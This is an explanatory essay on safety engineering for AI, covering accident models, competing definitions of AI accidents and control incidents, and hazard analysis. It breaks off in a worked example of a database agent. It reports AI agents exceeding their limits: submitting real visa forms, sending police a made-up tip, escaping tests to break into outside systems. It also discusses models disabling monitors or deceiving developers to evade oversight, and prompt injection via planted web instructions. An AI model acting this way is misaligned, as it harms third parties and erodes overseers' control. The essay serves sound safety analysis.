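# Safety engineering for AI: preventing accidents, keeping systems controllable and limiting harm

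## What safety engineering is and how it came to be applied to AI

Safety engineering is the practice of finding out how a system could cause harm, designing it so that it does not, and showing that the design works. A system is a set of parts that work together towards a goal, including the people who run it as well as the hardware and software. Airlines, nuclear operators, carmakers and chemical companies all depend on the practice. An early official version, the US Department of Defense's military standard *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), puts most weight on finding hazards early and then eliminating or controlling them. A 2012 edition, quoted in Fairley, Pyster and Squires's *System Safety*, sets the aim as "acceptable risk" within the limits of time, cost and usefulness. People who practise safety engineering therefore have to decide which harms they will not accept and hold the design to that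 decision, rather than promise zero harm.

### The basic words, applied to a garage door opener

In safety engineering, a *loss* is an outcome that the people responsible for a system have decided must not happen. For a motorized garage door, it could be the death or injury of a child. In *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) let anyone with a stake in a system add the loss of anything else they value, including sensitive data or a firm's reputation.

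A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions around it are bad enough. For the opener, the hazard is a door that keeps pushing down against something in its path. This causes no loss if the object is a cardboard box, but a child may die if no adult is near. Engineers work on hazards rather than directly on losses because the designer can choose whether the door keeps pushing but not what lies under it.

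An *accident* is an unintended event that results in a loss, such as the door pinning a child. An accident can still be foreseen. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a study of failed engineering projects, uses a definition in which the event is unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected". A *near miss* is an event that could easily have become an accident but did not, such as when a parent frees the child in time. An *incident* is any event worth recording because it caused harm or broke a limit set for the system, so a door that fails its reversing test should be recorded even if nobody was under it.

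*Risk* combines how likely a loss is with how severe it would be. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (1991) knew of 46 children aged two to 14 who died under garage doors from March 1982 to December 1990, roughly five a year. A homeowner would want to know the yearly deaths per opener in use, while a regulator might care more about the total. *Reliability* is the probability that a component or system does its specified job for a given time under given conditions. An opener that shuts the door on command every day for ten years is highly reliable, but without a reversing mechanism it will also shut the door on a child in the way. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable losses. It is a property of the whole system in use, including the motor, the door, the height of the wall switch and the household's habits.

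Investigators of these deaths came to see the openers' design as a cause, as well as children's behaviour. In an early warning, CPSC said that parents could have prevented some of the deaths by stopping children from playing with the openers; children were pressing the switch and racing the door out of the garage. In 1990 Congress passed a law requiring every new residential opener made after 1 January 1991 to meet rules against entrapment, including a reversing system. *Automatic garage door openers* reports tests of 50 openers with a resuscitation mannequin, a roll of paper towels and a block of wood. It attributes the deaths to faults in design as well as use by children. In one case an adult had started the door and left before it closed. ULSE, which writes the current standard, explains in *Expert Perspectives* that the door must reverse by itself and must also have an electric eye or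 a sensor on its edge. Engineers call each such measure a *barrier*.

### Accidents, misuse and attacks

An accident causes a loss that nobody wanted. In deliberate misuse, a person uses a working system to cause harm, for instance by having a chatbot write fraudulent emails. In an attack, an outsider makes the system act against the people who run it, for example by planting instructions in a web page that an AI system will read. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separates malicious use from malfunctions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps this division and classes both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions.

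Some safety engineers define safety more broadly. The *UMich Aero Lecture*, which teaches the systems approach to safety, counts intentional causes as well as inadvertent ones, and so includes security. One reason to keep security separate is that attackers look for the weakest barrier and choose when to strike, so failure rates from ordinary use are a poor guide to attacks. But the same barrier often protects against both accidents and attacks, which is a reason to treat them together. For example, a program without permission to move money cannot move it by mistake or for a thief.

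Most early recorded AI incidents were accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, found some malicious intent in eight of the 92 incidents then in a public database. That share may well have changed since, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* reports that incidents of misuse are rising.

### Four models of how accidents happen

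An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. It matters in practice because people find the causes their model leads them to look for (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025, *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*).

The oldest of the four treats an accident as a chain of events. In the 1930s Heinrich pictured five falling dominoes: a person's social background, a personal fault, an unsafe act or condition, the accident and the injury. Removing any of the first four keeps the last from falling. Engineers apply the same idea to physical equipment. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, operating pressure bursts it, and fragments hit people nearby. An engineer could break this chain by using a metal that resists corrosion, making the wall thicker than the pressure requires, or putting a screen around the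 tank. If the events are random, the engineer can also calculate the probability of the loss by multiplying the probability of the first event by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end of the chain.

An investigator must choose where to start a chain of events. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the DC-10 airliner trace a chain from a failed cargo door to a collapsed floor, failed hydraulics and a crash. In 1972 a DC-10 went through most of that sequence, but nobody died. Thomas recounts in *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop* that the pilot, Bryce McCormick, had earlier taught himself to fly the aircraft using only its engines. An investigator could name the door, the floor, or the decision to run all the control lines along that floor as the root cause, and each choice would lead to a different repair.

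In *Human error*, James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, compared the many layers of defence in hazardous technologies to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving (Reason, 2000). Harm gets through when the holes in many layers briefly line up. Some holes are *active failures*, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. Others come from *latent conditions* that designers and managers create long before an accident, such as too few staff, an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. An engineer who accepts this model repairs latent conditions first, because a single one can produce many different slips. Near misses are also valuable, because each shows where a hole is before anyone is harmed.

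Adding more barriers reduces risk less when a single cause can disable several of them, which is called *common-cause failure*. Suppose three barriers each fail once in a hundred times. If they fail independently, multiplying the probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three fail together. But if a shared cause, such as a power cut, disables all three once in a thousand times, they fail together about a thousand times more often than that. Wong and Pawlicki describe a radiotherapy clinic where a second physicist rechecks every treatment plan. In a busy week, both physicists are short of time and miss the same item. Wong and Pawlicki add that when a backup catches an error, people seldom notice that the first barrier let it through, so that barrier keeps getting worse. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that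 failure is random. That criticism applies more to multiplying the probabilities than to Reason's work, which traced many of the holes to management decisions.

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow examines the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a new safety device. Perrow judges that the operators would have handled any one of them easily. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

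Perrow blames two properties of the plant. *Complex interactions* means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. *Tight coupling* means that the system has no slack, so steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with no time to pause and no substitutes available. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since one teacher can stand in for another. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine and defeat its safeguards. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because the system's properties make it inevitable, even if it is rare. More safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. The advice to engineers is to simplify the interactions and build in slack. Where a catastrophe remains possible, Perrow would scale the system back or abandon it.

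This explains fewer disasters than one might expect, because Perrow attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes. A competing school, high reliability theory, points to aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres that have run complex, hurried operations for years with almost no catastrophic failures. They rehearse failure constantly and let the experts on the spot take over in an emergency. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two schools by considering how organisations change over time. On this account, a good organisation holds accidents off, but its daily practice drifts away from its written procedures, leaving it unprepared for a sudden demand. They also cite the point that an accident that must happen eventually may not happen within the system's working life.

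Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, begins with accidents in which no component failed. The Mars Polar Lander had to cut its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs signalled touchdown, but unfolding the legs also set off false signals. Although engineers could have expected this, the software requirements did not include it. The software therefore registered a landing and shut the engines off 40 metres above the surface, and redundant engines would not have prevented the crash.

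*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) treats such a loss as a failure of control. A controller, whether a person or a program, needs a goal that includes the limits it must keep, a means of acting, feedback about the state of the thing it controls, and an accurate model of that thing. False feedback made the lander's model false, which led it to issue a command that would have been right on the ground but was an *unsafe control action* in the air. Controllers form a hierarchy, with managers above operators and regulators above managers. The engineer writes down the limits the system must keep, then checks that each controller gets enough information, and can act soon enough, to keep them.

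Wong and Pawlicki report that healthcare staff find the approach's concepts unfamiliar and its diagrams hard to draw. In healthcare comparisons, the investigation method built on it found more causes than conventional root cause analysis, but finding more causes does not necessarily prevent more accidents. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, also defines risk without using probability, as the power of the controls to keep the system within its limits. This definition suits software, which does not wear out and often causes harm while doing exactly what its developers intended. It is less useful to a regulator who has to judge which of two designs will kill fewer people.

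### Three kinds of AI system

A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is often built into a machine with a fixed job, as a vision system is built into a car. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using its "Autopilot" feature hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the driver, Joshua Brown. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts that US crash investigators found that the system could not identify a crossing truck and that the car's design let the driver disengage for long periods. The engineer of such a machine knows the vehicle, the roads and the possible losses, and can build on the car industry's existing methods. The new difficulty is that nobody can inspect the learned component line by line to find out which scenes it will miss.

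A *general-purpose model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its hazards depend on what it is used for, so there is no fixed list of them. A paragraph about drug doses, for example, is harmless in a novel but dangerous on a hospital ward. Because the developer controls the training and the customer controls the use, it can easily happen that neither examines the system as a whole.

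An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools in pursuit of a goal, with limited supervision. Agents usually have a general-purpose model at their core, but test results for that model do not carry over to the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots. An agent issues commands and reads the results, which makes it a controller in Leveson's sense. It can also act faster than a person can follow, which is the kind of tight coupling Perrow warned about.

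### How the two traditions met

Machine-learning researchers took up the word "accident" in 2016, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The paper described five research problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want, and keeping a system's behaviour sound when conditions differ from those in training. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers from searches that ended in November 2023 and found that publications grew from 2016 onwards. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh regard this research as a natural extension of older safety engineering.

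Researchers from system safety were less satisfied. Dobbe objected that the 2016 programme concentrated on the model, its data and its objective, and neglected the setting in which people use it. Crime-prediction software, for example, can pass a test of statistical fairness and still lead to more arrests in neighbourhoods that the police already watch closely, and those arrests then become training data. Kroll and colleagues accept that safety and alignment benchmarks are necessary, but argue that they test a component and cannot establish that the whole system is safe. The 383 papers partly support these critics, since resistance to noisy data is a property of a component. Kroll and colleagues also set aside disasters from hypothetical future AI. Leveson's method does not require this, because it lets people name any loss they refuse to accept.

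AI agents made applying safety engineering to AI a practical matter. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described many companies as investing in agents. By 2026 the Singapore document described a rapidly growing number of agents and a rising number of incidents. It listed systems safety among the things agents need, along with sandboxing (running a program in a closed-off environment). Once a language model can delete files or send payments, a wrong output is a wrong command to a working system. Chemical plant operators have long had to decide who may issue such commands and who can stop them.

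### The order of the work

Each task in safety engineering draws on the ones before it. The people responsible for a system first decide what counts as an accident, then search for hazards that could lead to one. They set a target for risk and decide what evidence would prove that the system meets it. This requires measuring reliability, for which aviation is the usual comparison. Designers then limit the damage that any failure can do, and specify who or what must be able to observe, redirect, take over or stop the system. Trials test whether people can do so in time. The results go into a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. After release, operators report and investigate what goes wrong, and use the findings to update the list of hazards.

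## Deciding what counts as an AI accident

Preventing AI accidents requires defining what counts as one. The definition determines which events a company's staff record and investigate and, if it is written into law, which events the company must report. Researchers, international bodies and legislators define accidents differently, so the same event can count as an accident under one definition but not another.

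A case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026 is a good test of any such rule. Anthropic had set a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). An official reported one such visa application in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). All 20 were incomplete, the department processed none of them, and the official reported no compromise of its systems. Nobody was harmed, but the case prompted the first action of a new White House task force on AI, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

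### The definitions

Machine-learning researchers mostly start from the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which the paper words in three ways. The shortest is "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Another version attributes the behaviour to mistakes particular to machine learning, such as giving the system the wrong objective or training it carelessly. In the fullest version, a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. All three versions require harm and compare what happened with what the designer wanted.

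*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ties accidents to malfunctions, which could do more harm as machine learning spreads. This is close to everyday speech, where a machine accident means that something in the machine went wrong. But the definition would exclude the Mars Polar Lander if "malfunction" is read narrowly, because the lander crashed without any component failing.

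The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, builds its terms on harm instead. Its expert group took more than 18 months over them. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an *AI incident* as an event, or a series of events, in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be any of the following:

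- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an *AI hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Safety engineers instead use "hazard" for a state of the system, and they would call many of the OECD's hazards near misses.

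The most severe category on the OECD's scale is the *AI disaster*. *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, describes it as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. The OECD does not define when an incident becomes serious. Its report, as quoted by the research blog beSpacific, calls seriousness "context-dependent" and leaves it for further discussion.

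In October 2026, three US agencies took a different approach in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), their voluntary guidance on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The agencies were the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set, either to define the task or to maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company and causes no harm. A *control near-miss* is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

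Legal definitions set a higher bar. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report any *serious incident*. As Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, summarise it, the term covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest general-purpose models, uses *critical safety incident* for four kinds of event:

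- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury follows.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

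Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. Fischer and Presta call the California definition narrow and report that New York and Illinois have adopted essentially the same one in laws that take effect at the start of 2027.

### The choices behind them

Counting only harmful events as accidents is easy, but it discards useful evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts a batch of unintended actions into four categories and reports that they had "minimal real-world impact". The visa forms had little impact partly because they were incomplete and nobody processed them. A model that behaved the same way with a form that took effect immediately could have done real damage. Hoefer argues more generally for recording near misses because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what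 failed once.

If possible harm counts, almost anything can qualify as an AI accident. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from public sources. Its entry *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classes a government order as a hazard. No one had reported any harm, but the order suggested a credible risk that hackers would exploit the models. The monitor also records very small harms. In the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), a man missed a conference because a chatbot had wrongly told him that he needed no visa. Such a broad collection is useful for spotting new kinds of trouble, but a rise in its total is weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous.

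The international rules for investigating air accidents are firmer. They count an event as an accident only if someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is badly damaged or goes missing, and only if this happens between the time people board to fly and the time they have all left. Any other event that affects or could affect safety is an incident. Investigators can therefore sort most events within hours. AI developers can't copy these rules unchanged, because an AI system has no equivalent of boarding and leaving. An agent may reach outside organizations such as the State Department while it is still being tested, whereas an engine that breaks on a test stand can hurt only people nearby.

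For this reason the newer definitions cover development as well as use. The OECD's includes development, and NIST, NSA and CISA list development, evaluation and use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also includes agents that acted on the live internet during tests. Amodei and colleagues' fullest wording refers to a system "designed and deployed" for a task, but one of their five research problems is how a system can explore safely while still learning. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers agents that break out of a test.

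The definitions also differ over whose intention counts. Amodei and colleagues consider the designer's intention and the US agencies consider the operator's, while the OECD requires no finding about intention. Suppose an agent sends a payment to a stranger because a criminal planted the instruction in a web page it read. Under the US guidance, the payment is not primarily a control incident, because an adversary directed it. If nobody directed the payment, it may well be one. Under the OECD's definition, it is an incident in both cases, provided the money is gone. The US rule separates events that need different fixes, but an investigator has to find the cause before classifying an event, whereas the OECD's rule allows classification from the outcome alone.

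Even "uninstructed" can be hard to judge. In another test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model landed on a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the police a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions banned logins, purchases and personal data but "did not rule out form submissions". A strict reader could say that the model followed its instructions, since Anthropic had told it to perform tasks on web pages. The US definition deals with this by including implicit policies, since no operator needs to write down that an agent must not lie to the police. However, people will disagree about which policies were implicit.

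A harder case is a system that knowingly acts against its developer, for example by disabling a program it has correctly identified as its monitor. One view is that this cannot be an accident, because it resembles sabotage by an employee. The other is that it is an accident, because "unintended" refers to the intentions of the people responsible, and none of them wanted it. The *International AI Safety Report* leans towards the second view by classing loss of control as a malfunction.

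Defining accidents by what people intended has a practical advantage, because a model's intentions are hard to establish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Whether Claude knowingly attacked real organisations depends on what it believed was real. A rule based on the model's intention could not classify any of the four cases until someone established what Claude believed. Under the US definition, an investigator can compare the model's actions with the limits the operator set. The guidance lists exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by "human error" as one form of control incident.

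Even if such an event is called an accident, engineers should not treat it as random, because a system that works around its controls can look for the weakest barrier, as an attacker would. The US agencies therefore advise developers to assume, when designing security controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

### Five events under seven definitions

The table below applies each definition to the same five events. Three are real, and one of these is the visa forms case. In another, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. In the third, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other two events are typical cases. In one, a hospital scores patients' medical needs by the past cost of their care, so people who have had less access to care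 look healthier than they are. In the other, a criminal uses a chatbot to write messages that trick people into sending money.

The table shows only whether each event fits the wording of each definition. It does not account for when each law took effect, where the event happened or whether the company had to report it. The top row gives the definition from safety engineering, in which the people responsible for a system decide beforehand which losses they will not accept.

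| Definition | Fatal self-driving crash | Biased medical risk score | 20 visa forms | Hugging Face breach | Chatbot fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering: unintended event that results in a loss | Yes | Yes, if unequal care is a listed loss | Only if a false filing is a listed loss | Yes, if a breached third party is a listed loss | No: deliberate misuse |
| Amodei and colleagues: accident | Yes | Yes: wrong objective | Doubtful: unintended, but little harm | Yes | No: the user intended the harm |
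| Arnold and Toner: malfunction | Yes | Doubtful: the software worked as built | Probably | Probably | No |
| OECD: incident or hazard | Incident | Incident | Hazard at most | Probably an incident | Incident |
| NIST, NSA and CISA: control incident | No | No | Probably | Yes | No: a person directed it |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Yes | Yes, if it infringes fundamental rights | No | Disputed | Only if the harm to property is serious |
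| California SB 53: critical safety incident | No: not a model of the kind covered | No: not a model of the kind covered | No | Not clearly | No, short of a catastrophe |

The crash killed someone and counts under most of the definitions, but it is not a control incident, because the car drove badly without getting round any limit Uber had set. The visa forms fit the control-incident definition best, and Hoefer judges that they look "a lot like" one. The word "probably" is in the table because the guidance requires a significant action, and people can reasonably disagree about whether 20 forms that nobody processed are significant.

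A malfunction-based rule is most likely to miss the biased score, because nothing breaks or sets off an alarm, and the score may predict costs very accurately. The harm is spread over thousands of patients, none of whom can tell from their own treatment that anything is wrong. Amodei and colleagues' definition covers it, since the designer wanted to measure need but gave the system a different objective. The OECD's definition covers it too, and the title of an OECD article on incident reporting mentions biased AI alongside deepfake scams.

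The breach produced the sharpest legal disagreement. OpenAI called it a "significant security incident", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. It meets every part of the US agencies' definition, but that definition is in voluntary guidance. Fischer and Presta argue that the breach may not be a "serious incident" under the AI Act, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that the term includes cybersecurity breaches. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this breach was reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

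OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about their agents' break-ins insufficient and asked both companies for more information. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a different security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

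California's law is no easier to apply to the breach. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout by an AI agent has so far clearly met the state-law definition. If they are also right about Europe, agents broke into an outside company without crossing any of these legal thresholds. High thresholds have a purpose, because a regulator that receives a report of every odd action by an agent may overlook the few that matter. But these thresholds depend largely on how much damage an event does, and the damage in the Hugging Face case was a poor measure of how badly the controls had failed.

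A company can avoid part of this problem by recording the facts of each event before classifying it. If it logs the harm that followed, the instructions in force, any outside interference and the stage of testing or use, its staff can classify the event under any of the seven definitions, even if a definition later changes. The US agencies also advise developers to set severity scores for control incidents and near misses in advance, though they list a scoring method as an area for future work.

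### Does the designer's intent explain the accident?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested Amodei and colleagues' framework by finding real events that fitted three of its research problems and examining what had gone wrong. In their view, the departure from the designer's intent was seldom the most important part of what happened.

Raji and Dobbe matched the problem of safe exploration to the Tempe crash. Most press coverage focused on the failure of Uber's software to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Raji and Dobbe point out that the car was on a test drive, when mistakes are expected. The human operator, who was there to catch them, had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour after each trip but "rarely did so". The US crash investigators gave the official cause as the company's "inadequate safety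 culture".

Raji and Dobbe chose the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, as their example of harmful side effects. The contest exposed subscribers' private viewing records and led to a class action. The recommendations became more accurate, as Netflix had wanted, but the harm fell on other people. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have backed down without the threat of legal liability.

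Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system whose real objective takes too many resources to check often. Their example is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles. A new drug then received fast approval based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. No physician trusted the system enough to use it on real patients before the project closed.

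The intent-based definition correctly classifies the Uber crash as an accident, because nobody at Uber intended a death. But an engineer who looks only for the gap between design and behaviour will repair the pedestrian detector and leave the managers' habits unchanged. The definition wrongly excludes the Netflix case, because a harm that a company knowingly accepts is not unintended. Watson is weaker evidence against the definition. The hospital lost money and time, but the tool never treated a patient, and an engineer could reasonably say the doctors' caution worked as a barrier.

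In their defense, Amodei and colleagues were proposing research problems, not a scheme for investigating crashes. They say that privacy, security and fairness also deserve work but are outside their topic. Raji and Dobbe also chose their cases to match the framework's categories, so their three examples cannot show how often management or incentives are to blame across all AI failures. These points are fair, but they don't help a company decide what to investigate. For that, it is safer to define an accident by the loss and leave the cause open. Raji and Dobbe add that the people a system affects should help set its safety requirements, which would put harms like the Netflix disclosure on the list of losses before a developer decides to accept them.

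### Whether to keep the word

Some critics want to drop the word "accident" because, to many people, it suggests a single stroke of bad luck for which no one is to blame. Road safety campaigners have long preferred "crash", and in 2001 the medical journal *BMJ* banned "accident" on the grounds that most injuries are predictable and preventable. The objection is especially strong for AI. A biased risk score does harm every day for years, not in a single event. Raji and Dobbe say that Uber and Tesla both released products they expected to fail sometimes, and a company that does this can't easily attribute the failures to bad luck.

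US computer-crime law can already make it hard to hold anyone responsible when an AI system breaks into a computer. It requires proof that an attacker intended to gain unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta observe that when the system acts by itself, there may be no clear person who had that intent. A developer that calls its agent's break-in an accident is therefore choosing a word that suits its legal position.

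The main argument for keeping the word "accident" is that safety engineers use it without implying anything about whether someone could have foreseen the event or should have prevented it. The Tempe investigators were looking into an accident, and they still blamed the company's safety culture. The word also usefully distinguishes accidents from misuse and attacks. Hoefer notes that a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules, can produce the same headlines as an agent that crosses a boundary unprompted, although the two events are very different. A developer might respond to the jailbreak by making the model harder to manipulate, and to the unprompted action by cutting off the agent's access to the live internet.

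Replacing "accident" with "incident" would not help, because "incident" is just as bland and, as the table shows, even less consistent. The critics have a stronger case about slow, repeated harm. Engineers can address this by listing such harm as a separate loss, with a measure that someone checks regularly, such as how sick patients in different groups are when they receive the same score.

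## Finding the hazards before an accident happens

After a company decides which losses it will not accept, its engineers have to find out how the system could cause them. They do this through *hazard analysis*, which means searching the design for hazards and their possible causes, ideally while the design is still easy to change. Carmakers, nuclear operators and aircraft builders follow set procedures for this search. The leading AI companies appear to have looser procedures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that their published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method.

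Engineers mostly look for hazards using one of three methods, which start from the components, from the loss, or from the commands that people and programs give one another. This section uses one invented example to illustrate all three.

Suppose a small company sells garden furniture online. Its live database holds customers' names, addresses and orders, and the website reads from it and writes to it all day. One engineer looks after the software with the help of a coding agent, which can edit the website's code and run commands on the company's servers. The agent can also send any command to the live database, because the engineer once gave it their own login to save time. The company has a test copy of the database, and a backup program copies the live one every night. The engineer gives the agent a task, such as adding a field for delivery notes, and it carries out dozens of steps before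 it reports back. The engineer has told it to ask before changing live data.

### Starting from the parts or from the loss

*Failure modes and effects analysis*, or FMEA, works upwards from a system's components. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps. The analyst lists what each component is supposed to do and the ways it could fail to do it, then scores from 1 to 10 how severe the effect of each failure would be, how likely its cause is and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number*, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

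At the furniture company, the backup program might stop running without anyone noticing. An analyst could score this failure 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 216. A slow product search might score 3, 6 and 2, which multiply to 36. The multiplied score can mislead. A failure that scores 10, 2 and 2 comes to 40 and ranks just below a nuisance that scores 3, 7 and 2, which comes to 42, so a careful team looks at severity first.

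FMEA works well for a component with a definite job, like the backup program, or a process with fixed steps, like preparing training data, but poorly for a language model. A research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that a large model has no boundaries between its functions, which leaves the analyst without a list of functions to start from. Because FMEA examines one component at a time, it also tends to miss losses that occur when no component fails. If the agent sends a valid delete command and the database carries it out, needed data can be lost even though both worked correctly.

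A *fault tree* runs the other way. The analyst writes the loss at the top and works down through the events that would have to happen to cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events that are each enough on their own. The furniture company permanently loses its customers' records if something destroys the live data AND the backup is unusable. The first event has an OR gate below it, because the agent, the engineer or a failing disk could each destroy the live data.

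If the engineers know how often each event happens, they can calculate the probability of the loss. Suppose the yearly chances are 2% for the agent, 1% for the engineer and 1% for the disk, and one backup in 20 turns out to be unusable. If these events are independent, the OR gate gives about 4%. The AND gate multiplies that by 5%, so the company should expect the loss about once in 500 years. But the agent has the engineer's login. If that login also opens the backups, and the agent wipes them too, its 2% is no longer multiplied by 5%, and the loss becomes about ten times as likely.

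Fault trees work best when engineers can already name the loss and know how often each part of the system fails. Nobody has comparable failure rates for AI agents. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that public estimates of AI risk mostly measure what a model can do. Capability is one input to a risk calculation, but it doesn't show how often harm will follow. Even without failure rates, the furniture company can see from its tree that misuse of one login alone could cause the loss.

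### Starting from the commands

Leveson and Thomas's handbook describes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method. It builds on Leveson's view that accidents are failures of control, and suits systems in which people and software act on one another's commands.

The analyst first names the losses and the hazards that lead to them. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, suggest a way to do this for agents: list everyone with a stake in the system, write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. A customer of the furniture company values privacy, so a leak of addresses is a loss. Customers and owners would also count the permanent destruction of order records, and the owners would add a website that cannot take orders. Three hazards could lead to these losses:

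- H1: Records in the live database are missing or wrong.
- H2: Customer data sits where outsiders can read it.
- H3: The live database does not answer the website.

Next comes a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. In table form, a first attempt for the furniture company might look like this:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Engineer | Sets rules on access; declares a freeze on changes | A weekly conversation |
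| Engineer | Agent | Gives tasks, approves changes, stops the agent | The agent's messages |
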